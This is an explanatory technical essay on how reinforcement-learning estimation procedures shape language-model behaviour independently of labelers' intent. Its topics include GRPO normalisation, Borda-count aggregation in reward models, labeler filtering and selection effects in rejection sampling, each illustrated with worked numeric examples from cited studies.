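# Preferences that come from estimation procedures rather than from any labeler's intent

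## How a judgement becomes a training signal

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. The model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then learns from judgements of its own answers. People or another model grade or compare the answers, or a program checks the final result against a known solution. Reinforcement learning then makes answers that were judged good more likely. The labeler is whoever or whatever supplies the judgement.

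Before judgements affect a model, a program converts them into a training signal, the number that raises or lowers the probability of an output. To compute this number, the program samples answers, drops some, combines verdicts, and discounts or rescales them. These steps are the estimation procedure, and they can push a model in directions no labeler intended. For example, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the increase in the length of wrong answers during training to a formula that divides by answer length. Such a tendency is a procedure-induced preference, where "preference" means a systematic lean in the model's outputs and implies nothing about what the model wants.

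### From verdict to update

Suppose a model is given a competition problem and the training program samples sixteen answers from it. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability, and each sampled run from question to final answer is called a rollout. A checker finds that one answer is right, so that answer gets a reward of 1 and the other fifteen get 0.

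Human labelers mostly compare answers in pairs and do not all agree, so their judgements go through an extra stage before training. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard method. Developers fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r, to the labelers' comparisons. They use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the predicted probability that answer A beats answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. Training then uses the scores in place of the labelers' judgements, which reduces any disagreement between labelers to one number per answer.

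How strongly a reward of 1 changes the policy depends on the advantage, which is the difference between that reward and what the policy normally gets from the same starting point. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), takes the group's average reward as the normal result, subtracts it, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If only one of sixteen answers is correct, its advantage is (1 − 1/16)/0.242, or about 3.87. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) contrasts this with a group in which eight of the sixteen are correct, where the same answer's advantage is exactly 1 even though the checker's verdict on it is identical.

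*DeepSeekMath* also splits every training method into a source of data, a reward function, and an algorithm that turns the two into a coefficient on each token (a word or piece of a word). Labelers influence the reward function, and whoever wrote the training code controls the rest.

The coefficient does its work in the update. For every token in a sampled answer, the program works out which small change to the model's parameters would make that token more probable in its context. It multiplies the change by the advantage, so that tokens from better-than-usual answers become likelier and tokens from worse-than-usual answers become rarer. Then it averages over the samples and takes a step. This is the policy gradient:

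$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})\Big]$$

Here θ is the parameters, J the expected reward, π the policy, q the question, oₜ the t-th token, and Â the estimated advantage. Subtracting a baseline (the "normal result") does not change the average update, and Liu and colleagues include a short proof. The probabilities of the possible next tokens sum to one, so the updates that would raise each token's probability, weighted by how often that token comes up, add to zero. Any baseline that does not depend on the chosen token therefore cancels on average.

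### The GRPO objective

The simplest policy gradient method, REINFORCE, weights tokens by the reward itself and is very noisy. To reduce the noise, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the value function, to estimate the reward still to come, as *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes. PPO also takes several steps on each batch of samples, which can ruin a policy unless something limits how far it moves. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested the effect of a limit on seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Without a limit, one very low task score pulled the average down to −0.39. With the paper's limit, the average was 0.82.

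GRPO keeps the limit and drops the value network. Its full objective is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\underbrace{\frac{1}{|o_i|}}_{\text{division by length}}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big\{\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \underbrace{\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)}_{\text{clipping}}\,\hat A_i\Big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big\}\right]$$

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\underbrace{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}_{\text{division by spread}}}$$

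G is the number of answers in the group, and |o| is the length of an answer in tokens. The ratio ρ is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the answer. The last term, the KL penalty, grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training, and β sets the penalty's weight.

Dividing by length spreads an answer's effect on the update over its tokens, so each token of a long answer gets a smaller share. In the example of the sixteen answers, subtracting the average alone would give a correct answer an advantage of 0.94 if it were the only one and 0.5 if it were one of eight. Dividing by the standard deviation increases the ratio between those advantages from less than two to almost four. Clipping removes the gain from moving a token's probability beyond a band around its old value,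 commonly 20 per cent either way. It limits the ratio of new to old probability but not the advantage, as *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* notes, so a large advantage keeps its full size. Clipping also has no effect until the policy has changed. The original *DeepSeekMath* run made a single update per batch, so every ratio was 1 and clipping never took effect.

### The counterfactual test

Keep the judgements, change the procedure, and train again. If the learned behaviour changes, the change is procedure-induced.

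A policy in training keeps writing new answers, so no two runs will give the labeler the same ones to judge. Keeping the judgements constant therefore means using the same checker or reward model on the same questions. The test can only compare procedures, since all training uses one. A positive result shows that two procedures have different effects, but not which of them, if either, is neutral. If a change has several parts, the test also can't separate their effects. In their main comparison, Liu and colleagues removed both divisions from GRPO at once, so that comparison alone cannot show how much each one contributed.

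Unwanted behaviour also has other sources, which need different fixes. One is the labelers' own biases. Dumoulin and colleagues point out that real human feedback slightly favours longer answers, and a faithful procedure will reproduce that bias. They contrast it with a bias that comes purely from a formula. Their synthetic labeler's preferences were based on a model trained only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. Under the standard choice rule, this labeler still picked a short sentence over a long one about 97 per cent of the time, because every extra token makes a string less probable. A rule that corrects for length reduced this to 5 per cent.

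A reward can also specify the wrong goal. If a checker scores only the final answer, a lucky guess earns the same reward as a sound derivation, and even an error-free estimation procedure would train the model to guess wherever guessing is rewarded. Changing the procedure does not fix this problem, although it may change how fast the damage is done.

Some of a model's behaviour after this training may also predate it. Researchers took particular interest in the self-correction that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, showed after reinforcement learning. But when Liu and colleagues put 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model it was trained from, they found that its responses already included "Aha", "wait" and proposals to verify the problem.

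In practice, a preference can have more than one source. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) finds that the KL penalty carries the reference model's leanings into the trained model, even when the reward model represents human preferences exactly. In extreme cases, a divided preference ends up as 0 per cent against 100, which the paper calls preference collapse. These leanings come from the reference model, but a different penalty would have led to a different result, so they count as procedure-induced by the counterfactual test.

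### Bias, variance and direction

An estimator is a method for estimating a quantity from samples. It is biased if its average over many repetitions differs from the true value. Variance measures how far individual estimates scatter around that average, and the mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. Designers of training methods often accept some bias to reduce variance substantially. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual choice. Using the actual reward at the end of the rollout gives an estimate that is right on average but noisy. Replacing the later part of the rollout with the value function's prediction reduces the noise but introduces the value function's errors. In GRPO, an exact correction for answers that a slightly older policy generated would use a ratio for the whole answer, but according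 to *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), its variance is so large that practitioners use each token's ratio alone and accept the bias.

Whether a bias in an estimate matters depends on how the estimate is used. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when training ignores groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. The group average is an unbiased estimate of the policy's success rate over all groups, but not over the groups that remain. With eight samples of a question that the policy solves 10 per cent of the time, the paper's formula gives an expected average of about 18 per cent. This bias does not change the average direction of the update in the form the paper mainly analyses, where advantages are not divided by the group's spread. In that form, a uniform group has advantages of exactly zero, so it would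 have added nothing to the update anyway. Ignoring uniform groups makes the expected step larger when a question is kept, which exactly offsets the question being kept less often.

Conversely, noise with no bias can do harm, because errors in opposite directions need not cancel if they influence which samples come next. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) gives a simple case with two levers. Lever A always pays 0, and lever B pays 1 or −1 with equal chance, so both are worth 0 on average. A common algorithm called ε-greedy keeps an average of each lever's past payoffs, mostly pulls the lever with the higher average, and occasionally pulls one at random. After a lucky start, the algorithm keeps pulling B and its average drifts back towards 0, but after an unlucky start the algorithm rarely pulls B, so the low estimate persists.

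The probability that the algorithm chooses the safe lever approaches one, provided the random pulls keep getting rarer but never stop. Nobody programmed this risk aversion into it, and Haupt and Narayanan prove that either of two changes removes it: reweighting payoffs by how likely the algorithm was to choose that lever, or adding a bonus for levers it has rarely tried. Neither change alters the levers' actual payoffs, so this is about as clean a result as the counterfactual test can give.

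Policy gradients have the same weakness, because each update changes the policy that generates the next samples. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) used two options with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1. The baseline cancels on average, so each update is unbiased. But when the worse option is sampled, it scores 0 − (−1) = +1, and its probability goes up. A few such draws make further ones more likely. In 100 runs at each of three increasing step sizes, 5, 14 and 22 runs settled on the worse option.

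Chung and colleagues tested whether the amount of noise could be the explanation. They used three options worth 1, 0.7 and 0, and two baselines equally far above and below the one that minimises variance, so that both had the same variance. Some runs with the lower baseline got stuck on the 0.7 option, while all fifteen with the higher baseline reached the best option. These experiments use the natural policy gradient, a variant that takes very large steps on rare actions, and Chung and colleagues prove a convergence result in favour of the ordinary gradient. The percentages therefore do not carry over to language models, though the mechanism might. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) measures this mechanism using a concept from earlier work, the committal rate, which is how fast a policy approaches certainty about an action if that action is the only one it ever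 samples.

### A changed goal or a bad estimate

A procedure can shift behaviour by misestimating the goal, as with the levers, or by replacing it with a different one. Exact estimates fix the first problem, but when the goal has been replaced, they only make the policy learn the wrong behaviour sooner.

It is easy to confuse a biased estimate of one objective with a sound estimate of another, and GRPO has been described as both. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, class GRPO's advantage as a biased estimate and attribute the bias to dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) treats the same method as a sound way of optimising a different objective. If p is the probability of a correct answer, plain REINFORCE maximises p, averaged over questions, while GRPO maximises something close to arcsin(√p).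 This is because the standard deviation of right-or-wrong rewards is √(p(1−p)), and dividing the gradient of p by that gives twice the gradient of arcsin(√p). The curve is steep at both ends, so going from 1 to 2 per cent correct raises the objective about four times as much as going from 50 to 51.

Both descriptions are right. For a single question with a fixed correct answer, the swap looks harmless because both functions peak where the policy is always right. The difference appears only when the policy has to trade performance on one question for performance on another. Repairs are ambiguous in the same way. Yang and colleagues added a weighting to GRPO that strengthens the signal from hard questions, and scores rose on five mathematical benchmarks. We can't tell from those scores whether the weighting corrected an estimate or gave hard questions a larger share of the goal.

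Some training procedures do not optimise any objective. Many policy gradient implementations discount later rewards but leave out one of the discount factors that the theory requires. Nota and Thomas (2019) proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function. On some tasks it drives the policy towards the worst possible outcome, even with exact expected updates. Because such a procedure has no objective to identify, the only way to learn how it biases the policy is to compare what it produces with what another procedure produces from the same judgements.

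## Combining the votes of labelers who disagree

A reward model gives each answer a single score, so when labelers disagree, their preferences have to be combined. The standard Bradley-Terry loss combines them using a voting rule called the Borda count. Developers who use this loss get the rule with it, usually without choosing it. The rule favours answers that few labelers dislike, and the winner can depend on which other answers are in the comparisons.

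### Why the scores follow a Borda count

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model means finding the scores that make the labelers' recorded choices most probable. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what happens when those choices depend on something missing from the reward model's input. This hidden context, as they call it, can be who the labeler is, which instructions the labeler followed, or a lapse of attention. They prove that the scores then rank answers by Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats another answer from the same pool.

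The proof is short. Write p(a,c) for the share of labelers who prefer answer a to answer c. At the best-fitting scores, no small change to the score of a can improve the fit, which requires

$$\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big)=\sum_{c\neq a}p(a,c)\qquad\text{for every answer } a$$

The left side adds up the win rates the model predicts for a, and the right side adds up a's actual win rates. The fit therefore matches each answer's total but can be wrong about any particular pair. The left side grows with r(a), so if two answers face the same opponents, the one with the larger actual total must have the higher score.

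The match with Borda count assumes that all answers face the same opponents, which depends on how pairs are sampled. Siththaranjan and colleagues draw pairs uniformly at random, with unlimited data and a freely adjustable score for every answer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, allow any distribution, as long as both answers in a pair are drawn from it independently. The Borda count is then the win rate against an opponent from that distribution. If one answer mostly meets strong rivals and another mostly weak ones, the equation still holds for each, but their totals are no longer comparable and the ranking may change. Real reward models also can't adjust each score freely. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a reward function restricted to a linear form cannot reproduce Borda count.

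Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem on artificial data in which the options were numbers between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its own number to everyone, while one above 0.8 was worth twice its number to half the labelers and nothing to the rest. The average value therefore rises steadily from 0 to 1, but the Borda count drops from about 0.9 to about one half at 0.8, where labelers start to disagree. The fitted scores followed the Borda count.

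### How a hedged answer beats the majority's choice

Suppose the pool for a contested question contains a direct answer, a hedged answer and a refusal. Of the labelers, 51 per cent rank them direct, hedged, refusal, and 49 per cent rank them hedged, refusal, direct. The win rates are:

| | against direct | against hedged | against refusal | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | – | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.02 |
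| Hedged | 0.49 | – | 1.00 | 1.49 |
| Refusal | 0.49 | 0.00 | – | 0.49 |

Solving the equations above gives the hedged answer a score about 0.71 higher than the direct answer's, although a majority prefers the direct one. The reward model therefore predicts that the hedged answer beats the direct one 67 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 49 per cent. Training can then magnify the error. With a KL penalty of weight 0.1, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of hedging rather than answering directly by e^7.1, or about 1,200.

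If refusals are dropped from the comparisons, the direct answer wins by 0.51 to 0.49, although no labeler has changed their mind. By the counterfactual test, then, the lean towards hedging is procedure-induced. When direct and hedged answers are equally common, the hedged answer comes first once refusals exceed 2 per cent of the pool. The share of refusals depends largely on which model wrote the answers and how developers sampled from it. Halpern and colleagues raise the same worry about near-duplicates. A language model tends to write a few answers in many wordings, and the number of wordings can affect the scores even though it reflects no one's opinion.

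Other common choices change the winner too. Halpern and colleagues point out that many prominent pipelines collect several labels per pair and keep only the majority label. Fitting to these majority labels ranks answers by how many head-to-head majorities they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. The direct answer wins both its contests, so it comes first, but only if the panels are large. If only five labelers vote on each pair, the direct answer beats the hedged one in about 52 per cent of these five-person votes, and over many similar questions the hedged answer would still rank above it.

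Borda count also gives labelers a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If the 51 per cent pretended to like the hedged answer least, its total would fall to 0.98, the refusal's would rise to 1.00, and the direct answer would win with 1.02.

People disagree about whether the hedged answer should win. Borda count picks the compromise that no large group objects to. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring broad acceptability over deep support, and report the classic complaint that it gives bland answers an advantage over distinctive ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to respect majorities among the known defects that reward models inherit from Borda count. However, Borda count never overrules a unanimous preference. Everyone in the example prefers the hedged answer to the refusal, so the hedged answer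 scores higher.

The example shows what the loss does with a given set of opinions, but not that this is why actual chatbots hedge. None of these works ran the counterfactual test on chatbots trained with different labeler pools or voting rules.

### Choosing among more than two answers

Labelers sometimes see several answers and pick the best. The usual extension of Bradley-Terry makes an answer's chance of being picked proportional to the exponential of its score. The ratio between two answers' chances then stays the same whichever other answers are shown, an assumption called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

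In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) give a simple case where it fails. Half of a population prefers dogs and half prefers cats, so "dog" and "cat" each get half the votes. Adding "feline" should leave "dog" with its half, because only the cat lovers have a new option. But the three words have equal scores, so the formula gives each a third.

Fitting the formula to real choices turns this mistake into a preference. Suppose 60 per cent of labelers like one kind of answer and 40 per cent like another, and each query shows two answers of the more popular kind and one of the less popular kind. The 60 per cent split their votes evenly between the two popular answers, so the shares are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. To match these shares, the fit must score the less popular kind higher by ln(4/3). If each query showed one answer of each kind, the fit would instead score the more popular kind higher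 by ln(3/2).

Xu and colleagues reproduced the reversal with a language model. They collected answers to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" from GPT-3.5, which tended to be concise, and from GPT-4, which gave more detail. GPT-4 also simulated the labelers, preferring a concise answer 30 per cent of the time and an informative one 70 per cent. When each query held one answer from each model, the reward model agreed with the labelers on about 70 per cent of test pairs. When each query held one GPT-3.5 answer and three from GPT-4, agreement fell below 50 per cent and the reward model tended to score the concise answers higher, even though the simulated labelers had still picked a GPT-4 answer about 70 per cent of the time. The demonstration used only one question and a small reward model, but it comes very close to the counterfactual test.

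Standard training on pairs avoids this reversal, and Xu and colleagues suggest that converting a choice among several answers into pairwise choices might help. But counting the winner as beating every loser would not have prevented the reversal in their experiment. A concise winner would count as three wins over informative answers, while an informative winner would count as only one win over a concise answer. Concise answers would therefore get 0.9 such wins per query, and informative answers 0.7. A full ranking of the four answers would work better, because a labeler who wants detail would place all three informative answers above the concise one.

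Two less common methods, inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration, go wrong even with pairwise comparisons. They compare the probabilities of exact wordings, so an idea that can be worded many ways gets the combined probability of all of them. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer an idea with 10 wordings to one with 100. By the paper's formula, a model trained with inclusive learning would express the more popular idea only about 13 per cent of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to bias models towards long answers, since there are more ways to phrase a long message than a short one. They support this with theory and simulation but did not test it on a language model.

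### Split votes in real data

Averaging labelers' votes would be uncontroversial if they disagreed only because they made mistakes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two public datasets that had previously included only combined labels. They counted a pair of answers as split if labelers preferred different ones and at least one preference was more than slight. About 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2 were split.

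The researchers then read samples of the split pairs and sorted the reasons for disagreement into ten categories, with some pairs falling into several. The most common was verbosity, in 38 per cent of the MultiPref sample and 44 per cent of the HelpSteer2 sample. Formatting came up in 20 and 32 per cent, and prompts with more than one reasonable reading in 20 and 22 per cent. Errors in the answers played a part in only 14 and 24 per cent. The coders agreed with one another only moderately, so the exact shares are uncertain, but most of the disagreement looks like differences in taste, such as whether a labeler wants a short or a long answer, rather than noise in measuring a shared preference.

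Reward models mostly failed to distinguish pairs that split labelers from pairs they agreed on. One model in the study, trained on combined labels to predict helpfulness ratings on a five-point scale, scored the chosen answer an average of 1.57 points above the rejected one when labelers agreed, and 1.34 points above it when some labelers strongly preferred one answer and some the other. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small gap could identify split pairs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every individual label instead of the majority label made almost no difference. The Borda theorem does not predict this result, since under it two answers with a 51–49 split would get nearly equal scores if they were the only answers in the pool.

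Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, found a similar weakness with a different measure. Three people estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. A popular reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 for questions with a single correct answer, but only 0.57 for questions with several acceptable ones. The researchers then retrained the model to score two answers further apart when more of ten simulated labelers agreed on which was better. The correlation for questions with several acceptable answers rose to 0.63, while the other barely changed. The test set was small, so this gain is only suggestive.

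Hedging can also come directly from a labeler, such as a language model used as a judge. When Zhang and colleagues gave such a judge ambiguous requests, it scored answers that covered several readings at 8.48 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.94 for answers that asked the user to clarify. A chatbot trained on this judge's scores could learn to hedge this way whichever voting rule is used.

### Removing inconsistent labelers

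Another way to handle disagreement is to drop the labelers who seem unreliable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labels do not express a stable preference. In PRISM, a dataset of rated conversations, one labeler scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

Their main result concerns PluriHarms, in which 100 labelers rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. According to the abstract, filtering out highly inconsistent labelers flips the majority's harm label for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moves mean ratings by over 13 points. The details in the paper suggest smaller effects, because the 13.19 points are the difference between the more consistent and the less consistent half of the labelers. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one moves the overall mean by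 about 6.6 points.

The flips come from a simulation in which Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five labelers per prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from all labelers, drawing only from the consistent half flipped the labels of 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, and drawing only from the inconsistent half flipped 11. The abstract describes the first filter, which would have flipped about 11 per cent of the prompts. The two counts together come to 18.7 per cent, which may be where the headline figure comes from.

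It is also unclear whether the filter selects for accuracy or strictness. The study sorted prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and compared how much each labeler's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. This doesn't test whether labelers would rate the same prompt the same way twice, and a labeler who sees real differences between two privacy questions looks less consistent than one who rates everything about privacy as very harmful. More consistent labelers tended to give higher harm ratings, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and mean rating. Ghafouri and colleagues read this as evidence that inconsistency leans towards permissiveness. It could equally mean that the measure picks out strict labelers, in which case the filter would make the training signal stricter without making it more accurate.

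Either way, a developer who applied this filter as routine quality control would change what counts as harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filter would improve a reward model. Demographic, political and psychological traits poorly predicted which labelers were inconsistent, so developers could not rely on these traits to recruit more consistent labelers in advance. Even if they could, recruiting that way would change the judgements themselves.

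### The case for averaging

A reasonable defence of Borda count is that it can track average welfare. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for the case where hidden context adds an independent random amount to each answer's utility, drawn from the same distribution for every answer. Under a mild condition on that distribution, the fitted scores rank answers by their average utility.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives a guarantee that does not need the noise to be the same everywhere. It assumes that each labeler's choices follow a Bradley-Terry rule, so strong preferences produce nearly certain choices and weak ones nearly random choices. Distortion is the factor by which the best answer's average utility can exceed that of the answer a voting rule picks. If s measures how sharply choices follow utilities, Borda count's distortion is at most

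$$\left(\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}\right)^2$$

For s = 1 the bound is about 1.17, so the winner has at least 85 per cent of the best possible average utility. For s = 5 the bound is about 6.4, and the guarantee falls to about 16 per cent. If labelers vote by their rankings with no randomness, there is no finite bound. Randomness helps because it makes the win rates reflect how strongly labelers prefer one answer to another. A labeler who is nearly indifferent picks each answer about half the time.

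The defence fails when an answer matters a great deal to a few people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families. Information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students, is a slight nuisance to the majority and very valuable to the rest. Comparisons don't record how strongly people prefer an answer, so the reward model learns to favor answers that leave the grant out. Under Borda count, only an answer's percentile in each labeler's ranking of all answers matters. This gives less weight to extreme preferences, which hurts the low-income students but would also limit the influence of a fanatical minority.

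The better answer can also lose when a majority prefers it. In another of their examples, option A gives 60 per cent of people a utility of 10 and the rest 0, B gives 90 per cent a utility of 3 and the rest 1, and C gives everyone 2. The average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2, and A beats each of the others by 60 to 40. But B has a Borda count of 0.60 and A only 0.57, because 90 per cent of people prefer B to C. B corresponds to the hedged answer, and choosing it here loses more than half of the available welfare. With different utilities the hedged answer could be the right choice, for instance if the 51 per cent barely cared and the direct answer badly hurt everyone else.

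Numerical ratings would show how much people care, and fitting scores to them by least squares recovers the average utility. However, this requires ratings to have a stable meaning, and they may often lack one. One labeler gave the same greeting ratings of 10, 50 and 100.

### Keeping the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which replaces each answer's single score with a distribution over possible scores. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and another assigns probabilities to ten fixed score levels. Both are trained on the same comparisons as a single-score model. A wide distribution suggests that a factor missing from the data divides the labelers, and more data of the same kind would not narrow the distribution.

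They tested it on comparisons that used two standards, helpfulness and harmlessness, without giving the reward model the standard used for each comparison. In the original data the prompts revealed the standard, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel half by the opposite one. They then measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. They also measured how often its scores matched labelers' judgments of helpfulness on harmless prompts.

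| Reward model | prefers harmful answer | accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten levels, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten levels, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

When they ranked answers by average score, both versions that learn a distribution preferred harmful answers more often than the standard model did. The cautious versions did better because they judge an answer by the bottom 1 per cent of its distribution, so a reply with high marks for helpfulness and terrible marks for harm ranks low. These figures describe reward models choosing between finished answers, on data arranged to make the conflict hard to detect. The study did not train a chatbot with these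 reward models.

The distributions did pick up the conflict. In the mean-and-variance version, the visible text explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness labels alone, 77% for harmlessness labels alone and 53% for both together. Zhang and colleagues built similar models using the strength of each labeler's preference as well as its direction. Their best model scored 0.65 at identifying split pairs in HelpSteer2, where ordinary models had scored below 0.5. That is enough to flag some contested answers for review, but it would miss many. Their mean-and-variance model matched the ordinary ones in predicting which answer labelers preferred.

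The cautious approach of judging each answer by whoever likes it least also introduces a bias, because it favours answers that nobody strongly dislikes. In the earlier example, that is the hedged answer, which no one ranks last. A developer may want this bias for harmful requests, but for ordinary questions it could encourage more hedging than Borda count does.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe a way to postpone choosing a voting rule. A developer can train a model to predict p(a,c), the share of labelers who prefer one answer to another, and apply a rule to the predictions afterwards. Borda count and the Copeland rule both need only these shares. With the three answers above, Borda count would select the hedged answer and the Copeland rule the direct one from the same model's predictions, and the developer could see both results before training a chatbot on either.

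## Learning only from what was tried or kept

A model can learn an unwanted preference even when the checker scores every answer correctly, because a program decides which answers to try and which ones the model learns from. When those decisions depend on earlier scores, some errors last longer than others and some successes count for more.

### Why bad luck lasts longer than good luck

In the earlier example with two levers, the ε-greedy algorithm came to avoid the risky one. Haupt and Narayanan's proof tracks the running total of the risky lever's payoffs. Suppose ε, the share of rounds in which the algorithm picks a lever at random, is 10 per cent. The algorithm then pulls the risky lever in 95 per cent of rounds while the total is above zero, but in only 5 per cent while it is below. New payoffs therefore correct a lucky start quickly, but take 19 times as long to correct an unlucky one.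 The total has no tendency to rise or fall, but it spends most of its time below zero because it moves more slowly there. As ε shrinks, the total moves even more slowly when negative, and the chance of finding it above zero vanishes.

Economists and psychologists call this the hot stove effect, a name from Denrell and March's *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001). Someone who gets burned stays away from the stove and never learns that it is usually cold. Denrell and March argued that any process that repeats past successes is biased against risky and novel options. Slower or less precise learning reduces the bias but also makes the learner more likely to stick with options that really are poor.

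A learner can come to underrate an option just by sampling it less after a bad start, without avoiding it completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gives an example in which a learner draws two payoffs from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If their average is positive, the learner draws ten more, and otherwise just one more. A first average of +1 is expected to fall to 0.17 after ten new draws, while a first average of −1 is expected to rise only to −0.67 after one. Across many learners, the mean final average is −0.141, and about 59 per cent of learners end up below zero. Denrell shows that Bayesian learners, who allow for sample size, are right on average, but that most of them still guess too low when payoffs and prior beliefs are bell-shaped.

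### What the theorem needs and how to repair the algorithm

Haupt and Narayanan's theorem requires the probability of a random pull to fall slowly enough that the probabilities over all pulls add up to infinity. It also requires one option to have a fixed payoff that no other option beats on average, and the others to have symmetric payoffs. In simulations, the preference for safer options persisted when payoffs were skewed and, in a weaker form, when no option had a fixed payoff. Even when the risky option paid between −1 and 1.2, making it slightly better on average than the safe option's certain 0, the algorithm favoured the safe option for a long time.

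The first repair divides each payoff by the square root of the probability with which the algorithm chose that lever. If that probability is π and the payoff is r, the running total's variance per round is π × (r/√π)² = r², the same above and below zero. The total therefore no longer gets stuck on one side of zero because it moves more slowly there. The proof covers two levers with mean-zero payoffs, one of them fixed. It also requires the rate of random pulls to fall more slowly than one over the square root of the number of rounds. The repair failed in simulation when a third lever was added.

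Dividing by the full probability, the standard way to remove bias from such an estimate, made the algorithm risk-seeking. The variance per round becomes r²/π, which is larger when the algorithm is less likely to choose the lever, so the total now gets stuck above zero. The correction that removes bias from an estimate can therefore differ from the one that removes a preference from behaviour.

The other repair adds a bonus of ρ√(log t / N) to each lever's average, where t is the number of rounds so far, N is the number of times the algorithm has pulled that lever, and ρ sets the size of the bonus. A neglected lever's bonus grows until the algorithm tries it again. This works for any number of equally good levers if ρ is large enough. In simulations, a ρ of 2 was large enough, but 0.02 was too small.

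### Keeping only the answers that pass

Developers seldom train language models with ε-greedy, but they often use a blunter form of selection. In rejection sampling fine-tuning, a model writes several answers to each problem, a checker discards the wrong ones, and the model learns to imitate the rest. Besides removing wrong answers, this has the unintended effect of shifting the training data toward problems the model already solves reliably. If the model attempts each problem eight times, a problem it solves 90 per cent of the time contributes 7.2 answers on average, and one it solves 5 per cent of the time contributes 0.4. The easy problem gets 18 times the weight of the hard one, which contributes nothing about two-thirds of the time.

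Real problem sets are about this uneven. According to *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026), the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct almost always solved about 40 per cent of the problems in the DeepMath dataset and almost always failed about 18 per cent.

Whether the tilt is an error depends on the goal. Let p be the model's success rate on a problem. Imitating a correct answer moves the model along ∇log p on average, and eight attempts yield an average of 8p correct answers, so the expected total update is 8p∇log p, which equals 8∇p. This is the plain REINFORCE update, which maximises the average success rate. A designer who has that goal and samples new answers at every step has no bias to correct. Many pipelines instead collect the answers once and train on them for several passes, so the equivalence holds only for the first small step.

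Small changes in bookkeeping give a different goal:

| Procedure | Weight of 90% problem | Weight of 5% problem | Ratio | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight attempts, pool all correct answers | 7.2 | 0.4 | 18 to 1 | p |
| Eight attempts, average each problem's correct answers | 1.00 | 0.34 | 3 to 1 | close to log p |
| Sample until eight answers are correct | 8 | 8 | 1 to 1 | log p |

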